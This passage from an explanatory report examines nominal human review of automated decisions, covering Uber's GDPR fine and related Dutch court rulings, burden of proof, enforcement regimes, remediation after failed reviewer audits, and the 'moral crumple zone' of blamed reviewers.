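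The GDPR caps a fine of this kind at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to PPC Land, Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the authority could have fined it up to about €1.78 billion. It fined Uber about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. The published summary doesn't split the amount between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers.

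Uber disputes both the finding and the amount of the fine. CNA reports that the company says its policies include human reviews and a chance to contest suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. That last claim contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine would then be about €6.5 million per driver, but that count covers only one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended temporarily.

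Uber has appealed, and in October the European Data Protection Board said there was no final court decision yet. The amount may well change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled in court or were still being challenged by companies.

### Why a nominal reviewer is harder to punish

An investigator can fairly easily prove that nobody was involved in a decision, for instance with a log showing that an account closed the moment a rating fell below a threshold. But if the company has a nominal reviewer, the log contains a name and a time, and the investigator has to show that this person contributed nothing.

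The Uber fine may reflect this difference. The CNIL lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. It doesn't list permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber says always had a human reviewer. But the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined several of those decisions in April 2023 and found that the review wasn't "much more than a purely symbolic act". The authority may have left them out for other reasons, such as the scope of the French complaint.

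*Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the 2023 ruling, describes how the review was supposed to work. Software checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of fraud rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, they were to consider facts beyond the software's information. An auditor using a checklist would probably have passed this arrangement.

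The court asked what the staff had done in the cases of the four drivers who sued. Uber didn't explain how the staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement from the group that brought the case, adds that the team worked in Krakow and that Uber hadn't made the team members' qualifications clear. The court therefore treated these three deactivations as solely automated, reversing the lower court's decision, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023).

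The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. An interviewer can ignore everything a driver says, so an auditor would want the interview notes and examples of interviews that had changed the result.

The court also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, for withholding information from drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" among the things drivers had asked about. Ola and Uber argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets. The court held that withholding everything was disproportionate.

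These rulings are useful to auditors but did little to punish symbolic review. The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had led to their deactivation and roughly how much each had counted. Uber didn't comply for two drivers, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 for failing to explain the decisions, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Regulators don't seem to have imposed anything like the 2026 fine on a company whose human review was only symbolic.

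### Who has to prove what

In a civil case, the person who makes a claim normally has to prove it. But under Articles 5 and 24 of the GDPR, the organisation must be able to show that it complies. Zwenne (2023), in *Webinar Basiscursus AVG & UAVG*, contrasts these rules and asks whether the Uber ruling partly reversed the burden of proof. It seems to have done so, since Uber lost in the case of three drivers largely because it couldn't show what its staff had done.

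Zwenne also describes a March 2023 case against Facebook, in which the Amsterdam District Court held that the company had to prove its data processing was lawful. One reason was that Facebook held most of the relevant facts. The court still rejected the claimants' argument that Facebook's American and Dutch companies shared responsibility, because the claimants hadn't specified which processing they meant.

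It would be sensible to divide the burden of proof for human review in the same way. The applicant would have to show that the organisation used software to help make a significant decision about her, and the organisation would have to show what its reviewer did. She can't reasonably be asked to prove more, because she hasn't seen how the reviewer worked.

An applicant may struggle to get even basic information. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the GDPR's right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Under that limit, the organisation owes her an explanation only if the human review was nominal, which she may need the explanation to prove. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation although the decision wasn't fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will help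 with some high-risk systems by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role even when a person made the decision.

### Presuming that a decision was automated

The EDPS has suggested that the law could presume decisions are automated if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An organisation that disagreed would have to prove that its reviewers had made a real contribution.

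Suppose that at each of two lenders, software recommends refusing 10,000 loans and loan officers confirm 9,700 of the refusals. The first lender's logs show that officers opened the bank statements in nearly every case and took about as long as a careful reading requires. In a test, they caught 51 of 60 planted errors. The evidence suggests that these officers agreed with the software so often because it was usually right, so this lender can rebut the presumption.

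The second lender recorded only the final decisions. Its officers may have been equally careful, but it can't prove this, so all 9,700 refusals would count as automated. That is harsh if the officers did their job, but it seems fairer than the alternative, because the lender could easily have kept a log and the applicants couldn't have.

The presumption would also remove an incentive to delete logs. A third lender might have thorough logs that show its officers confirming refusals without opening a single document. If applicants had to prove that the review was nominal, this lender would be better off without the logs. Under the presumption, it would gain nothing by deleting them.

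If lawmakers defined heavy reliance as agreement above, say, 95%, they would in effect set a minimum override rate, with the same problems. It would be better to apply the presumption whenever a score or recommendation normally settles the result. Logged viewing times can also be misleading, since an officer can leave a bank statement open while she makes a phone call, so courts should give more weight to test results.

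The presumption that a decision was automated is easier to justify for remedies than for fines. If a court applies it wrongly, the applicant gets a second review that she didn't strictly need, which takes the lender perhaps 20 minutes. Before imposing a fine of hundreds of millions, a regulator should have positive evidence that the review was inadequate, and it usually has the power to demand the records or test the reviewers.

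### How the enforcement systems compare

| Route | Who can act | Main sanction or remedy | Main weakness when the reviewer is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Data protection authorities | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover; orders to change or stop the processing | Investigations are slow and the reviewer's contribution is hard to disprove |
| EU AI Act | Market surveillance authorities | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the system | The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
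| Colorado's Act | The attorney general only | Court action if the company doesn't correct the violation within 60 days | Applicants can't enforce the Act themselves |
| UK data protection law | The ICO | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover; enforcement notices | The statutory code doesn't exist yet |
| Private claims under the GDPR | The people affected | Compensation, disclosure or a court order about the decision | Claimants need money, time and evidence |

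The percentages in the table apply to large companies. Smaller ones can face fixed maximums instead, such as €20 million under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is the higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover, but for small businesses it is the lower of the two. Each EU country also decides how far the AI Act's fines apply to its public bodies. For a benefits agency, an order to reopen cases would achieve more than a fine, which would mostly move money between public accounts.

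The AI Act borrows market surveillance from product safety law. An authority can demand a system's documentation, order the provider to correct the system, and restrict it or take it off the market. These powers work well for a fault that affects every customer, such as a screen that hides the original documents. They work less well when reviewers are overworked, because the same product may be safe at an agency with enough staff. The authority can also act against a deployer that breaches its own oversight duties, but it will have to visit the workplace to detect a breach.

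Colorado's 60-day period for correcting violations (a "cure period") could encourage quick repairs, and it is fair to a company that made an honest mistake. But a lender could rely on nominal reviewers for a year, wait for the attorney general to notice, and then hire proper ones. If the lender only has to change the process for future applicants, the people it refused during that year get nothing. The attorney general should insist that the correction include their cases.

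A company can also argue that it never owed the applicant a review because one wasn't "commercially reasonable", although it needs evidence for this. For now, the federal court order restricting enforcement further reduces companies' risk.

The UK's planned code of practice should make it easier to show that a review was inadequate, although failing to follow it won't automatically break the law. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that Uber's process might have been unlawful even under the UK's looser rules, which still require safeguards. A UK regulator might therefore find it simpler to punish missing safeguards than to argue over how automated the decision was.

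Private claims can give people remedies that a fine can't. None of the €824,990,000 fine goes to the drivers, but in 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to restore several drivers' accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court gave a default judgment without hearing Uber's side, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. CNA reports that the digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

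Such claims usually depend on outside help. A union and a specialist organisation supported the drivers in the 2023 cases. Someone who loses a £400 benefit payment is very unlikely to hire a lawyer to find out whether an official opened her file, even if she has a good case. So regulators are still needed for small losses spread across many people, although they also act rarely. PPC Land cites official statistics showing that the Dutch authority imposed a fine in only 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023.

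### What to do after a failed audit

An organisation shouldn't wait for a regulator before it acts on a bad audit result. Suppose an audit of the invented agency finds that its reviewers correct only 25% of wrong refusals, against a target of 80%. The agency should first stop issuing refusals that depend on those reviewers. It can keep approving applications, because pausing approvals would hurt applicants without preventing any wrongful refusals.

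A pause can also do harm, since a person whose case is pending has no income either. The agency receives about 1,000 recommended refusals a month. It could borrow experienced caseworkers to decide these cases from the original documents, without seeing the recommendations. This would take about 333 hours a month. If it can't find enough caseworkers, it should make provisional payments to applicants who couldn't otherwise pay for rent or food. It should also switch off any program that stops an emergency advance before a person has decided.

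The next step is to fix the cause. If reviewers have 12 minutes for files that need 20, the agency has to hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. If they decide well only when the recommendation is hidden, the agency should change the screen so that they record their own view before seeing it. Training makes sense only if the audit showed that reviewers lacked knowledge, though many organisations will be tempted to order it anyway because it is cheap and does not change the daily quota.

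The agency then has to retest the reviewers with new planted cases before it lets them confirm refusals again. If they catch 50 of 60 errors (83%), their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. If they catch 55, it is probably at least 82%. The agency should also check that they haven't reached their score by overturning correct refusals along with the wrong ones.

After that, the agency should write to everyone whose refusal the old reviewers confirmed. The letter should say that nobody can be confident the refusal was properly reviewed, that it may still be correct, and what the agency will do next. Writing before the retest would send people's questions to the reviewers who had just failed. But the agency should immediately contact people who can't wait, such as those who face eviction or are about to run out of time to appeal, and extend the appeal deadline for everyone.

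### Reopening 11,640 refusals

The hardest decision is what to do about past cases. In the year covered by the blind re-review, the agency's reviewers upheld 11,640 refusals, of which about 720 were wrong. The agency could reopen all 11,640 cases or invite the people it refused to apply again.

The table assumes that retrained reviewers now meet the agency's standard, correcting 80% of wrong refusals and wrongly changing 1% of correct ones. It also assumes that 30% of the people the agency wrongly refused accept the invitation, as do 15% of the others, and that each hour of review costs £60.

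| | Reopen every refusal | Invite people to apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Files to read | 11,640 | 1,854 |
| Hours at 20 minutes a file | 3,880 | 618 |
| Cost | £232,800 | About £37,100 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 576 | 173 |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 144 | 547 |
| Correct refusals wrongly overturned | 109 | 16 |

The invitation costs less per corrected mistake, but it leaves more than three-quarters of the wrongly refused applicants without their money. Reopening every case costs about £196,000 more and helps about 400 more people, at roughly £485 each. If the benefit is worth £400 a month, that is little more than one month's payment.

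The table makes inviting people to reapply look better than it is. An agency usually judges a new application on the applicant's present circumstances and pays only from the new date. A woman who should have received £400 a month since March, and who applies again in December, would lose £3,600 in arrears. If she has found a job in the meantime, the agency would correctly refuse the new application and never discover that it had owed her money. She would also have to collect her documents again to correct someone else's mistake, much as people did under Robodebt.

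The main argument against reopening everything is that about 94% of the refusals were correct. Most people would get the same answer a second time, some after hoping for a different one. The work would also take the two existing reviewers more than a year and a half if they did nothing else, so new applicants would suffer unless the agency hired temporary staff. These are reasons to organise the work well, but at an error rate of 6% they don't seem strong enough to justify leaving hundreds of people unpaid.

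The agency can start with the files where errors are most common. If one in ten refusals involves an applicant whose documents aren't in English, and 15% of those refusals are wrong, the group contains 1,164 files, of which about 175 are wrong refusals. Reviewers could read all 1,164 in 388 hours, and would find errors about three times as often as in the other files. The agency can also search its database for known faults, such as a recorded income exactly ten times the previous month's.

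If errors were much rarer, at say 0.5% of the refusals, reopening all of them would correct about 47 at a cost of nearly £5,000 per correction. A targeted search and an offer to reopen any case on request from its original date would then be a reasonable compromise. The law might still require more, because without meaningful review even the correct refusals could count as solely automated decisions.

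### Blame placed on the reviewer

When a failure becomes public, an organisation may be tempted to blame the person whose name is in the log. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human worker absorbs the blame for a system's failure, even if they had little control over it, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

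One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators who misjudged the situation. A benefits reviewer would be in a similar position if the software's summary left out a payslip and her manager later asked why she hadn't noticed the applicant's low pay.

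Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how to use personal data normally answers to the regulator and to the people affected. But it can still discipline or dismiss the reviewer afterwards. It can also use her signature as a public excuse, as officials did in several of the cases Green describes.

An audit can show whether it is fair to blame a reviewer. In the earlier example, reviewer A caught 37.5% of wrong refusals and reviewer B caught 12.5%. B's manager should find out why she did worse. But A also fell far short of 80%, so replacing B with someone as good as A would still have left the catch rate much too low. If both had 12 minutes for a 20-minute task, whoever set the schedule is more responsible than either reviewer.

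Lawmakers could keep liability with the organisation by barring it from using a reviewer's signature as a defence when working conditions made proper review impossible. They could also require a named senior manager to approve the staffing level and target catch rate before the system goes live, so that there is a record of who accepted the risk. If the provider's scanner caused the errors, the agency should be able to recover its costs from the provider under their contract, but it should pay the applicants first so that they don't have to wait for the two organisations to settle their dispute.

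Reviewers who can't be blamed may stop trying, since accountability appears to affect how much people defer to machines. Employers can still expect reviewers to explain their decisions and attend debriefings on the errors they missed, and a reviewer who invents notes about documents she never opened deserves discipline. But it would be wrong to dismiss a reviewer for missing errors while working at the speed her employer demanded.
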